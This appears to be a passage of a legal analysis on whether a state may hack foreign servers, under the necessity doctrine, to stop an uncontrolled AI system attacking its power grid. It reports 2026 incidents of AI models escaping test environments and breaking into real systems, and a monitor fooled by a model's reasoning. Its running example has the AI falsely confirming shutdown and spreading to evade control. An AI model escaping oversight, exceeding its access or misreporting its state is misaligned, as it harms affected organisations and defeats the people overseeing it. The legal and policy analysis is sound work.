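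A must give the provider enough evidence to act on. If A sends a list of addresses and won't explain how it got them, a careful provider may well refuse. B could then argue that A had an alternative available and didn't properly try it. A may need to protect intelligence sources, but it can usually share the times of the commands and the addresses they came from.

If the provider refuses, A may be able to order it to act. The provider is based in C, but it has customers in A and may have a subsidiary or equipment there. A can order the subsidiary to close an account it manages, or to block traffic passing through equipment in A. These orders count as lawful alternatives because A would be enforcing its law on its own territory.

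The law is less clear if A orders the subsidiary to switch off machines in B. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Governments disagree about whether a state does this when it orders a company at home to act abroad.

Most of the practice concerns data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it in another country. Since August 2026, the European Union's e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, within eight hours in an emergency. The EU rules are weak support for A acting alone, because the member states agreed to them in advance. Neither law is a model for ordering a shutdown, since a company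 can hand over a copy of data without stopping any machine.

A would argue that it is only regulating a company in A, and that the company may switch off its own servers. B would reply that A is disabling servers in B through an intermediary. B could add that a company acting on A's instructions may count as acting for A under the law of state responsibility. A has the better argument if the subsidiary already manages the servers as part of its ordinary business. A's argument is weaker if the subsidiary only sells subscriptions and A is threatening its staff with prison to make the parent company shut the servers down.

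A should try the order before it hacks the servers, whether or not the order is lawful. If it is lawful, A has a lawful alternative to hacking. If it is unlawful, it would probably still infringe B's sovereignty less than hacking would, because the provider could stop one account without breaking into anything. Manton's exception, under which a state must choose the smaller breach of the same obligation, would then require A to prefer the order. And if A's courts regularly order companies to produce data from abroad, A can hardly tell B that it didn't try this option because such orders are illegal.

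A cannot enforce an order against the provider's headquarters in C. It can ask C's government to use its powers over the company, and should do so when it contacts the provider. Formal legal assistance between states often takes months, so A would need to reach a duty officer in C who can telephone the company. B's government may also have power over the provider's staff and premises in B, but A would have to ask B to use it.

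### How botnet takedowns have worked

The closest practice is action against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control through command servers, often in several countries. Emotet and TrickBot were botnets that helped criminals break into companies. Lumma, a program that steals passwords, relied on a similar network of servers and domain names.

| Target | Who acted | What companies did | Time taken | What came back |
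|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, October 2020 | US Cyber Command and, separately, Microsoft with an American court order | Hosting companies and other partners helped to disable 120 of 128 servers | 12 days from the court order | TrickBot survived and was helping to spread Emotet a year later |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police and prosecutors from eight countries, with Europol and Eurojust | More than 20 American hosting companies received FBI warnings about compromised addresses | German police had been investigating since August 2018 | Emotet returned in November 2021 |
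| Lumma, May 2025 | Microsoft with an American court order, the US Justice Department, Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre | Domain name companies helped to cut off about 2,300 domains | Eight days from Microsoft's lawsuit to the announcement | The security company Trend Micro saw activity close to its old level by July 2025 |

These operations took far longer than 36 hours, but much of that time was spent finding servers spread among many companies and preparing court cases. A already has a list of 300 addresses, all belonging to one provider, so the later stages of the takedowns are a better guide to how fast it could move. In May 2025, the US Justice Department seized two of Lumma's domains, and two days later it seized three more that the operators had set up as replacements.

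The return of all three networks does not help A's case much, because A's own operation might not last any longer than a provider's shutdown. A needs the servers to stay off only until its crews reach the last ten substations. If the provider can keep them off that long, its shutdown is a lawful alternative even if the AI system reappears elsewhere a month later.

The Emotet case also shows why A might want the servers intact. After taking control of the command servers, police used them to send infected computers an update that removed Emotet in April 2021. If A wipes the servers in B, it may lose its best chance of finding out what the AI system has left inside the grid.

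Of the three cases, only TrickBot is known to have involved a military cyber force acting alongside the companies. In late September 2020, before Microsoft had its court order, US Cyber Command began sending infected computers false instructions that cut them off from TrickBot's command servers. The case gives little guidance on what a state must try first when it relies on Article 25, because the United States did not publicly plead necessity and has not accepted that an operation of this kind necessarily infringes another state's sovereignty. A might still cite it as an example of a state that did not wait for providers.

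### Whether the companies would already know

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that if the provider and the developer have done nothing about a serious danger, they may not have noticed it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the models used an internal service for storing software components to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep the models separate. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, the day after the service became unstable and stopped.

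Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only on 23 and 24 July. It told the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, added a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had not found until August.

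Each Claude run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An AI system could therefore do great harm within A's 36 hours and months before its developer found out. Anthropic has since introduced live monitoring, which it says reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. But another of its new monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A should not take a developer's silence as proof that the developer has investigated the problem and can do nothing.

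In the PyPI incident, the host acted long before the developer knew. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time fifteen real systems had run it. PyPI didn't need to know that an AI model was responsible, and neither would the provider in the running example. A would only have to show the provider that the servers were attacking A's grid.

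Reporting duties might alert someone sooner, but A could not count on hearing about the danger in time. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to give their national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. OpenAI (2026) says its safety framework is meant to meet requirements that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law generally allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows up to two days for a first report on serious disruption to critical infrastructure, which is longer than A has.

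These periods all start when the company learns of the incident, and not every foreign state in danger receives the reports. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but they found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A provider's night staff may have no rule for when to disconnect a paying customer. A would have to explain why this is such a case.

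### When A may skip the request

Article 25 does not list the circumstances in which a state may act without contacting the provider. Lahmann has proposed a special treaty for cyber emergencies that would require a state to inform both the server's operator and the host state before hacking in. The state could go ahead only in extreme urgency, or if those it informed were unable or unwilling to act. He modelled this on the convention adopted after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. His proposal is not existing law, but it fits the Commentary's rule that only an available alternative defeats the plea.

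A can rarely claim that it did not know whom to ask, because it can look up in minutes, in public registries, which organisation is responsible for a block of internet addresses. The registered company may be only a reseller or the owner of the building, but it can usually pass on an urgent message.

Reaching someone with authority may be harder. Three days after Anthropic began contacting the victims of its tests, it still had not reached one of them. A single unanswered email would be very weak evidence that the provider is unreachable. Before drawing that conclusion, A should try the provider's security desk, its offices in other countries, C's government and the companies that connect the provider to the internet.

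Some hosting companies deliberately ignore complaints and advertise this to criminals. State A need not ask such a company to investigate its own customer, but A may still be able to act lawfully through the carriers that connect the company to the internet. In 2008, two carriers disconnected McColo, an American hosting company that many spammers used, and spam worldwide fell by more than half. If the provider hosting the AI system has a similar record, A should ask the provider's carriers to disconnect it, although this could also cut off innocent customers.

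Even an honest provider may have lost control of its own systems. If the AI system has taken over the software that manages the servers, the provider may send a shutdown command and get a false confirmation. Models have misused OpenAI's internal storage service, which shows that they can exploit a company's ordinary tools. But staff at the data centre could still unplug the network cables, so A should ask whether anyone is there before it gives up on the provider.

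A also has to consider whether its request could reach the AI system. Hosting companies often forward complaints to the customer, which may be the AI system itself. If the system learned of the complaint, it might copy itself elsewhere or start the blackout early. A can reduce this risk by telephoning a senior member of the provider's security staff and asking the provider to cut the connections before doing anything else and not to notify the customer.

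To skip the request, A would need evidence about this particular system. Records showing that the system had read the provider's support messages would be strong evidence. A general claim that advanced AI systems are deceptive would not be enough, especially since Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of its four incidents. A must also show that alerting the system to the request would make things worse. If the system has no other servers to move to and cannot bring the blackout forward, learning of the request would not help it much.

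### The request in the running example

A's cyber agency calls the provider's security desk in C while the crews are still driving to the substations. It sends the 300 addresses and a log of the commands, and asks the provider to disconnect the servers without warning the customer. The provider finds that one account rents all 300 servers. The engineers have already identified 40 that carry the connection to the grid, so the provider can start with those.

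Suppose the servers have powerful graphics processors and are running a published model. The developer confirms that it cannot stop the model from its own systems, so A has to rely on the provider. The provider's duty engineer is willing to help but needs a lawyer's approval, which takes five hours. A's own officers could disable the servers in ten minutes, but asking the provider remains an available alternative as long as A would still have time to act if the provider fails. If the lawyer says no, A can order any subsidiary the provider has on A's territory to act and ask C's government to intervene.

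If the lawyer approves and the engineer disconnects the 40 servers, the commands should stop and A does not need to hack anything. But suppose the commands continue because the AI system has taken over the provider's management software and is falsely reporting that the servers are off. The provider then tries to send someone to pull out the cables, but the data centre in B belongs to another company, which refuses to open the doors at night without an instruction from the police. The provider has done what it can, and A now needs B's government to get someone into the building.

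## Asking the host government

B's police could end the emergency by ordering the data centre's owner to let them in. But officials in A may be tempted to act without asking, because B might refuse, leak the plan or take hours to reply.

### Whether A must ask at all

Article 25 does not expressly require a state to notify anyone before it acts out of necessity. The International Law Commission did include such a requirement for countermeasures in Article 52, under which the injured state must first call on the other state to comply. B therefore cannot argue that A automatically loses its necessity plea because A acted without notice.

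A would still struggle to meet the "only way" requirement without first asking B, the host state, for help, because cooperation with other states counts as a "way" and B has powers at home that A lacks. B can send police to the building, order the company to disconnect the cables or have the electricity cut off. If any of these would have stopped the AI system in time, disabling the servers remotely was not the only way to save A's grid.

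B can also make A's own operation lawful by consenting to it. A cannot show that B's consent was unavailable until it has asked for it or has a good reason for not asking.

Lahmann similarly thinks a state should normally notify the state of origin before it uses intrusive measures, unless there are strong indications that asking for help would be futile or counterproductive. In a 2021 report, a United Nations group of government experts wrote that an affected state "should notify the State from which the activity is emanating". Lahmann says the report acknowledged a general obligation to notify, though not in connection with necessity. "Obligation" is too strong, because the experts were explaining a norm that *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes as voluntary. A would not break international law just by ignoring the guidance,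 but B could use it to show what governments expect of each other.

The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration supports Lahmann's view by analogy. The two French officers in the case had helped to sink the Greenpeace ship of that name in New Zealand in 1985. The tribunal considered each officer's removal from Hao separately and asked whether France had made a "good faith effort" to obtain New Zealand's consent.

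In December 1987 France asked New Zealand to let it evacuate one of the officers, Major Mafart, who was ill. New Zealand wanted its own doctor to examine him first, but France would not let a New Zealand military aircraft land on Hao, and flew him to Paris without consent. A majority of the tribunal excused this removal, though not France's later failure to send him back. In May 1988 France removed the other officer, Captain Prieur, saying that her father was dying. The tribunal found that France had not tried in good faith to get New Zealand's consent to her removal and had broken its obligations.

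A has no such agreement with B, but the first removal suggests that a state that asks and gets no agreement may still have a defence. The second suggests that A should not treat telling B about an imminent operation as asking.

Treating a request to the host government as part of proving that there was no other way fits Article 25 better than treating it as a separate duty, since the text contains no such duty. The difference matters if A doesn't ask and it later emerges that B's cabinet had already decided to refuse any foreign request that night. A could then argue that asking would have changed nothing, whereas if asking were a separate duty, A's plea would fail anyway. Relying on this argument would be a large risk for A, because B holds the records and has every reason to say that it would have helped.

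### When asking could make things worse

In *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, Deeks (2013) considers when a state acting in self-defence may skip the request to the host state. She expects governments to insist on an exception where the host state is colluding with the attacker or would tip it off. The risk from a tip-off is greater in cyber operations because a warned attacker can easily switch to servers in another country. But Deeks warns that a broad exception would favour the attacked state's security too heavily over the host state's sovereignty.

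B's government has no obvious reason to warn an AI system that nobody controls. An official might leak the request by accident, but A can reduce that risk by telephoning, as it can with the provider. The remaining risk would rarely justify not asking at all.

Deeks points out a less respectable reason for not asking, which is that a state can often keep a cyber intrusion secret or plausibly deny it. A will have to plead necessity only if B finds out, and it will then have to explain why it did not at least call B first.

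### What to put in the request

*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study by the Berlin think tank interface, reproduces the Organization of American States (OAS) procedure for contacting another government about a cyber incident. The caller cites the agreed procedure, describes the incident, asks for information and says how urgent the matter is. The official who takes the call either answers at once or promises to look into it and, where appropriate, estimates how long that will take.

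State A needs B to do something and not just supply information, so its request should be more specific:

- **Evidence.** Logs of the commands reaching A's substations, with times, and a short explanation of why the engineers expect a blackout.
- **Servers.** The 300 internet addresses, the 40 that carry the connection to the grid, and the street address of the data centre.
- **Action.** A police instruction to open the building, so that a technician can unplug the network cables of those 40 servers without erasing anything.
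- **Deadline.** The time by which the servers must be offline, and what A expects to happen otherwise.
- **Help.** A telephone number for A's engineers, and an offer to guide the technician through the work.
- **Consent.** If B cannot do this itself, permission for A to disable the 40 servers remotely for a stated number of hours.

A could easily forget to ask for consent to the remote operation. If it asks only for police help and B replies that no officers are free, A still does not know whether B would have agreed to the operation.

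A should also make clear that it is not accusing B of anything. The United Nations experts said that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because it comes from that state's territory, and that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it. A junior official in B may be more willing to reply if the message includes both points.

B may ask how A knows where the commands come from. Deeks thinks such questions can cause real difficulty, because the attacked state may not want to reveal its technical abilities and the host may not want to explain how it would stop the attack. As with the provider, A should be able to avoid most of this difficulty by sharing logs from its own grid.

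### Which channels to use

The UN has a global directory of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) reports that 92 states had nominated someone when the directory opened in May 2024. By February 2025 the total was 116, according to *Agenda item 5* (Digital Watch, 2025), so about 40% of UN members were still missing. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the Pacific island states asked for continued support for governments that had not yet completed their nominations.

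Even if B is in the directory, A may not get a quick answer. Dominioni describes a test in which the UN emailed the contacts and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. If B took that long, confirming receipt alone would use up two-thirds of the 36 hours. Governments have also not agreed on a standard form for messages, although the UN circulated an example in March 2025.

Regional contacts may work better. UNIDIR (2023) found that a few of the secretariats running regional networks measure how long their contacts take to respond. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members also include the United States, Canada and the Central Asian states, has a consultation procedure for serious cyber incidents. Its members practised the procedure in 2024 and 2025, but interface found that no state had used it in a real case. Members of the Organization of American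 States (OAS) did use their network's contacts in a real case, during a 2022 ransomware campaign by the criminal group Conti.

Police have separate networks. Each party to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must keep a contact point available day and night, and interface calculates that 85% of OSCE states have signed or ratified the convention. A newer UN convention, adopted in December 2024, provides for a similar network, but it takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, so A should check whether it is in force and whether B has joined. These contact points help with criminal investigations, chiefly by preserving data and collecting evidence. A's police can open an investigation into the break-in without knowing who is behind it. But a contact point may have no power to switch off a server, and the Budapest Convention sets no fixed time for completing a request.

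National computer emergency response teams are more likely to understand a technical message straight away, and their staff may already know each other. In the July 2026 transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Tonga's delegate says that existing relationships brought rapid help after a 2025 cyber attack on the country's health system. These teams have no common response time either. B's team may also lack the power to make a private company grant access, in which case A should ask it to find an official who can.

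That official may be easier to reach through an embassy or a call between ministers. Australia told the July meeting that the UN directory does not replace diplomatic channels, and the EU said it was most useful where governments had no other contact. Some governments keep emergency lines to each other. *Putting Cyber Norms in Practice* (Kerttunen and Tikk, 2021) uses the United States and Russia as its main example of how states handle requests for help. In 2013 the two countries agreed to also use the permanent link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for serious cyber incidents.

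A should therefore try several channels at once and tell each contact who else it has approached. Vanuatu's delegate pointed out in July that in a small administration the same few officials often run all the channels. Five uncoordinated messages could slow those officials down.

### How B's answer affects the plea

If B consents to the remote operation, A does not need to plead necessity, so the only-way requirement does not apply. The consent has to come from someone with authority to consent for the state. A "go ahead" from an engineer at B's emergency response team is probably not enough, so A should ask a ministry to confirm it. If B agrees that A may disable the servers until noon and A keeps them offline until evening, A needs another defence for the extra hours.

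Deeks suggests that governments could give this kind of consent in advance. The United States already has agreements with other countries that let each side board the other's ships if it suspects them of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Two governments could similarly agree that each may disable a server on the other's territory if the server is attacking a power grid and the host's contact point has not answered within an agreed time.

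B may prefer to deal with the servers itself, for example by cutting off electricity to the whole data centre. A might prefer a remote operation, which would preserve the servers' memory and show what the AI system was doing. Deeks thinks the attacked state should accept the host's plan if a reasonable state would expect it to work, and probably even if this means losing some intelligence. Under Article 25, A has even less choice, because losing useful information is normally just an inconvenience. It would be more than that if A needed the information to find a program that could still cause the blackout.

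Deeks also notes that a state can see almost immediately whether a cyber measure has worked, which is a good reason to let the host try first. If B's technician unplugs 30 of the 40 servers and then leaves, A can check whether commands are still arriving. A might meet the only-way requirement for the remaining ten, but only after asking B to unplug them and checking that ten servers are enough to cause a blackout that A cannot prevent within its own territory.

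If B asks for proof and A can answer in time, B's help is still available and A does not meet the requirement. If A holds back logs that it could safely share, B can say later that it would have acted on them. But if B keeps asking for evidence that nobody could produce before the blackout, or repeats questions that A has already answered, A can argue that B's help is not really available.

If B does not reply, its silence is not consent, and it does not prove that B would have refused. A can still meet the requirement if it used channels likely to reach someone and could not wait any longer without losing its chance to act. A's position is stronger if B acknowledged the message and then went quiet than if the message may have gone unread.

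B may also say that it cannot help, perhaps because the nearest police officers are hours away or nobody in B knows how to isolate the servers. The UN experts suggested that a state in this position consider seeking help from other states or private companies. A should therefore repeat its offer of engineers and its request for consent. If B says it can't do the work but doesn't object to A doing it, A probably has the consent it needs. If B can do nothing and will not let anyone else act, A has no lawful options left that involve B.

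The same is true if B refuses, but A must consider B's reasons. If B says a hospital keeps its patient records on the same machines, the operation may seriously impair one of B's essential interests, which would defeat A's plea. If B says the provider's engineers are an hour away from regaining control, A may have to let them finish.

Suppose B's own intelligence service is running the AI system. B could stop it, but a request would show B how much A knew and might lead it to start the blackout early. Lahmann's exception covers this sort of case. But A would need evidence that B was responsible, and the servers' location is not enough. With good evidence, A would do better to rely on countermeasures, which do not require it to show that there was no other way. If the blackout were serious enough to count as an armed attack, A could also claim self-defence.

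A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If A is wrong about B's involvement, B has committed no wrong and A cannot justify its action as a countermeasure. A could plead necessity instead, but it would then have to explain why it never asked for help from a government that turned out to be innocent.

### When a refusal breaches B's own obligations

B may break international law by refusing to help. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed sailors. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It added that controlling the territory does not by itself prove that the state knew. A's request is therefore useful even if B refuses, because B can no longer say it was not told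 about the AI system.

Once B learns of wrongful cyber activity on its territory, or receives notice of it in good faith, the UN experts would expect B to take "appropriate and reasonably available and feasible steps" to deal with it. B would not have to monitor everything that happens on its networks. UNIDIR traces this norm to the duty of due diligence, which is disputed. Algeria told the United Nations meeting in July 2026 that the duty is fully applicable.

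The norm also fits an uncontrolled AI system badly, because it concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which only states and a few other bodies can commit. A's case is closer to the experts' guidance on critical infrastructure, under which states should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity from their territory aimed at another state's critical infrastructure. B might reply that a system without an operator has no malice. A's best answer would be that it objects to B's own conduct, because B knew that machines on its territory were about to cause a blackout and chose not to intervene.

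Whether B is in breach would depend largely on what it could have done. Suppose its police are ten minutes from the data centre and A has sent the logs, but the minister refuses to act because he does not want to upset the building's owner. If the duty binds B, B has probably breached it. A breach is less clear if the police need a court order that takes a day to obtain, because the experts expected states to act consistently with their domestic law.

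A breach would allow A to take countermeasures against B, as long as they are proportionate, do not involve force, and are reversible as far as possible. A must first have called on B to comply, but its original request counts if it was worded clearly enough. In an urgent case, A does not have to give separate notice of the countermeasure or offer to negotiate first.

B would also object that countermeasures must aim to make B comply, whereas A would be doing B's job for it. A could weaken this objection by telling B that it will restore the servers as soon as the police take over. Since both the duty and its breach are open to dispute, A should also prepare to plead necessity.

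### Why A cannot borrow the "unwilling or unable" test

Some governments use a similar test in self-defence. Deeks describes a hypothetical case in which the armed group Hezbollah uses servers in Turkey to disrupt an Israeli air force command centre, and two jets crash. In her view, Israel may disable the servers if Turkey consents, or if it is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. She would expect Israel to seek Turkey's cooperation first and give it adequate time to respond. Israel should then make a reasonable assessment of Turkey's abilities and plan, considering Turkey's past behaviour.

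A could use these steps as a checklist for its dealings with B, but it could not use the test itself to justify a plea of necessity, because Deeks assumes an actual or imminent armed attack. A would struggle to show one.

The test also concerns only the host state, while the only-way requirement covers every lawful means of protecting the grid. A could prove that B was both unwilling and unable to help and still lose, because a filter on A's own network would have stopped the commands or because the provider could have disconnected the servers from C.

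Deeks would also allow the attacked state to argue that the host is "unable" to act responsibly if the host's plan would harm bystanders and the attacked state's plan would not. This argument is less useful under Article 25. Suppose B plans to cut off electricity to the data centre, which would interrupt service for several hundred local businesses, while A could disable just the 40 servers. B's plan would still save A's grid without breaching any obligation that A owes. B is entitled to decide how much disruption to accept on its own territory, so A would have to let B go ahead.

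B's refusal also would not lift the limit on the use of force, so A could not safely treat the refusal as permission to destroy the servers.

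## How the time available changes what must be tried

If B's government agreed to send police into the data centre, but they would arrive two hours after the blackout began, A would not have to wait for them. Under the Commentary, other lawful means defeat A's plea only if they are "available", and a measure that cannot work before the harm occurs is not available in any useful sense. The International Law Commission did not spell this out, but it follows from the wording of Article 25, because a measure that comes too late is not a way to "safeguard" anything.

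Urgency therefore shortens the list of alternatives without relaxing the test for those that remain. Suppose A has one hour left, and the provider could disconnect the servers in 20 minutes if A paid several million euros in compensation to the provider's other customers. A must pay, just as it would if it had a month. It need not wait for a software patch or a vote in parliament, because neither would come in time, but it cannot bypass the provider just because its own officers are quicker.

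### Calculating the decision deadline

A can work out how long it has for the alternatives by subtraction:

Decision deadline = time until the harm − time the remote operation needs − safety margin

The result is the latest time A can start the operation and still expect to prevent the blackout. No court or government has adopted this formula, which just expresses the word "available" in numbers. In the running example, the blackout is 36 hours away. Suppose the operation takes four hours. Switching off the servers takes ten minutes, and A's officers need the rest to get in, confirm that they have the right machines, and check afterwards that the commands have stopped. With a two-hour margin for mishaps, A has 30 hours to try everything else.

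A does not have to use all 30 hours. If by hour 12 the provider has failed, B has refused and the crews cannot reach the last substations, A gains nothing by waiting. But if B's minister is still considering the request at hour 12, A will have to explain why it could not give him another 18 hours.

Each alternative also has its own latest starting time. If B's police need 12 hours to disconnect the servers after the first call, A has to call within the first 18 hours. If A first calls at hour 25, it has little basis for arguing that the police were too slow.

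An alternative is harder to judge if it would finish after the deadline but before the blackout. Suppose B's police promise to be at the data centre by hour 33. If A waits and they don't come, it has only three hours left for a four-hour operation. If the police were almost certain to arrive on time, B can argue that A should have waited. If they were as likely as not to be late, waiting would put the grid at risk, and A has a fair case for starting at hour 30. A could also start then but delay the final ten-minute step until the police have had time to act. B would avoid the shutdown if they arrived, though on the French and African view A would already have broken the law by getting into the servers.

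B will want to know how A chose its safety margin. A two-hour margin is easy to defend for a four-hour operation. A 20-hour margin would need a technical reason, because it would cut the time for trying alternatives from 30 hours to 12.

### Three versions of the running example

The figures below are illustrations. A real government would have to get its own from its engineers.

| Time until the blackout | Operation and margin | Time for alternatives | What A can try | What would come too late |
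|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 4 hours and 2 hours | 30 hours | Isolating most substations, the provider, the developer, the governments of B and C, a police visit | Crews for the last ten substations |
| 10 days | 4 hours and 2 hours | 234 hours | All of these, plus crews for every substation, patches, clean backups and a court order in B | Formal legal assistance that takes months, a redesigned grid |
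| 2 hours | 30 minutes (prepared) and 15 minutes | 75 minutes | Cutting connections at single sites, blocking addresses, calls to the provider, the developer and B's government | Crews, new patches, court orders, police who are not already nearby |

In the 36-hour version, A will run out of time if it tries one thing after another. Suppose isolating the substations takes six hours, the provider needs six (five of them for its lawyer), C's government needs eight and B's police need 12. In sequence that comes to 32 hours, two more than A has, so B's police, who come last, would not get the full 12 hours they need. If A starts everything at once, it will have all its answers after 12 hours, with 18 left for a second attempt. Different people do the work, so running the requests in parallel adds very little work for A.

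Some requests depend on others. For example, State A needs the police only if the provider's own shutdown command fails. But it can warn State B's ministry at the start that this might happen and ask it to keep officers ready.

With ten days, A may not need the operation. The crews can reach the last ten substations on the second day, and the makers of the heat pumps have time to write an update. Even a contact in the UN directory who takes 24 hours to confirm receipt is worth emailing. If A acted on the first day, its plea of necessity would almost certainly fail. If the danger remains after nine days of serious effort, A has much better evidence that nothing else works.

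With two hours, A could not use its four-hour operation, because the deadline for starting it would have passed four hours before A learned of the danger. A needs an operation that it has prepared in advance. Preparation also helps A legally, because a 30-minute operation leaves 75 minutes to try telephone calls first. A can write its tools and decide who gives the order without accessing any computer in B. Breaking into the provider's servers months earlier to be ready would be a separate intrusion, and A would need a separate defence for it.

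Most of the 75 minutes would be spent finding people with authority. OpenAI can halt a research job within 35 seconds, but only after someone decides to. State A should have separate officials call the provider, the developer and B's government at the same time, while the grid operator cuts whatever connections it can.

A does not have to make calls that are bound to fail. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, a study of the law of self-defence, Roscini (2026) explains that a state does not have to try peaceful means first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. The same reasoning should apply to necessity, although on Manton's stricter view of mistakes, A would bear the risk of being wrong. If B's ministry says that the nearest police are three hours away, A can stop pursuing a police visit. An official's hunch that nobody in B answers the telephone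 at night is a much weaker reason not to call, because a two-minute call would have tested it.

Roscini also notes that in self-defence, once an armed attack is under way, lawyers presume almost conclusively that peaceful means will not stop it. A could not rely on a similar presumption against B, because B has not attacked anyone. Even if the first substations have already lost power, A must still use the provider if the provider can save the rest.

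### "No moment for deliberation"

The most extreme statement on urgency comes from the *Caroline* correspondence. In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, told Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, that Britain had to justify its raid on the ship by showing a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming" and left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also wanted proof that warning the people on board would have been useless or impracticable, and that the raiders could not have waited for daylight.

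The British had described the raid differently. According to the Commission, lawyers advising the government had called it "absolutely necessary as a measure of precaution", and people usually have some time to think before taking a precaution. The two governments settled the matter in 1842 by agreeing that "a strong overpowering necessity" could sometimes justify such an intrusion.

If Webster's formula were read literally, A would lose in all three versions, including the one with 75 minutes. The only-way requirement would also be odd, because a state with no time to deliberate cannot look for alternatives or contact anyone. Article 25 is less strict. In the Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity" and said nothing about deliberation.

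Webster's requirement that a state show it could not wait for daylight is more useful to B than his famous phrase. If A breaks into the servers at 3 a.m., B can ask why it could not wait until morning to reach the provider's lawyer. A has a simple answer in the two-hour version but none in the ten-day version.

### Acting early because the last chance is closing

The Court accepted in the same case that a long-term peril might count as imminent once the state establishes that it is "certain and inevitable". Hungary could not establish this, because it feared slow natural processes whose effects nobody could easily assess. If A has logs showing that the AI system will black out the grid in ten days, A may well be able to. It would then meet the imminence condition but would still have to try the alternatives that 234 hours allow.

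Now suppose that the blackout is ten days away, but that within 48 hours the system will have copied itself to machines in a dozen countries. After that, disabling the 300 servers in B would achieve nothing. A would have to count back from when it loses its chance to act, not from the blackout, and would have 42 hours (48 − 4 − 2). May A break into the servers more than a week before any harm?

The Tallinn Manual's test for imminence, which worried Schaller, would help A here. Lawyers have debated the idea mainly in relation to self-defence, where they call it the "last window of opportunity". The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* describes a growing preference for judging imminence by the whole context, particularly where terrorism or weapons of mass destruction would make waiting catastrophic. Under that approach, a state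 may use force in its last window of opportunity even if the attack is not close in time.

Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) argues that hardly any states have adopted the test. Only the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia had claimed the right it describes, and Israel probably joined them when it defended its strikes on Iran in June 2025. Four states are far too few to make customary law. In *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, O'Meara (2025) accepts that the speed of cyber attacks gives states a reason to want more latitude, but warns that states could abuse the test if the window can open long before the attack.

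This debate does not decide A's case, because it concerns the use of force and A is trying to avoid using any. That might justify giving A more latitude, but a state acting in self-defence normally strikes its attacker, and B is innocent. A would be safer relying on the Court's words about a certain and inevitable peril than on a test that most states have not endorsed.

Even supporters of the last-window test would ask a lot of A. A post about the strikes on Iran on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, sets two conditions. The state being struck must have irrevocably committed itself to an attack, and the strikes must be the last feasible chance to stop that attack, with no peaceful alternative left. The post finds no public evidence that Iran's leaders had made such a commitment.

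An AI system has no leaders whose decisions A could uncover, so A would have to look at what the system has done. O'Meara distinguishes preparing the ability to attack, such as by planting malware, from acts that show a commitment to attack. Dormant code in A's substations would be preparation. Opening and closing breakers at more sites each day, as recorded in logs, would be much closer to a commitment.

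The second condition is harder for A to meet, because A may still be able to save the grid after its last chance to disable the servers has passed. Once the system has spread, A still has eight days to get crews to the substations and clean out the controls. Losing the chance to disable the servers matters only if nothing else could protect the grid in those eight days. That could be true of the million heat pumps if their makers had gone out of business and nobody could update them, but not of ten substations that need a few more staff.

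### Estimating how fast the AI system will move

All these calculations start from an estimate of when the harm will occur, and for an AI system that estimate may be poor. The best evidence is what the system is doing. Suppose it has taken over 92 of A's 200 substations and is taking three more an hour, and the engineers expect the blackout when it has them all. At that pace, the remaining 108 will take 36 hours. If the system doubles its pace, they will take 18, and A's deadline moves from 30 hours to 12.

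A should not assume such a jump just because software can be fast, since that does not establish when a particular grid will fail. The Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents worked for hours, not minutes. Another system might be much quicker, but A needs a sign of that, such as a sudden increase in rented servers.

Often the engineers can only give a range for when the blackout will come. If they expect it in 24 to 60 hours, A has between 18 and 54 hours to try the alternatives. A would be sensible to send every request as if only 18 hours were left, then check the logs again before acting. If the system has barely advanced by then, the deadline is now later and A has to keep trying. If A never revised its first deadline, it might disable the servers when the danger was still days away.

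A may also be tempted to exaggerate the urgency. If it claims 12 hours when its engineers say 36, the time for alternatives shrinks from 30 hours to six, which rules out B's police, who need 12, even though they have time to act. Telling the provider that the blackout is an hour away might get a faster reply, but it would also give B a recorded statement that A's own engineers contradict.

### Time spent finding out who is responsible

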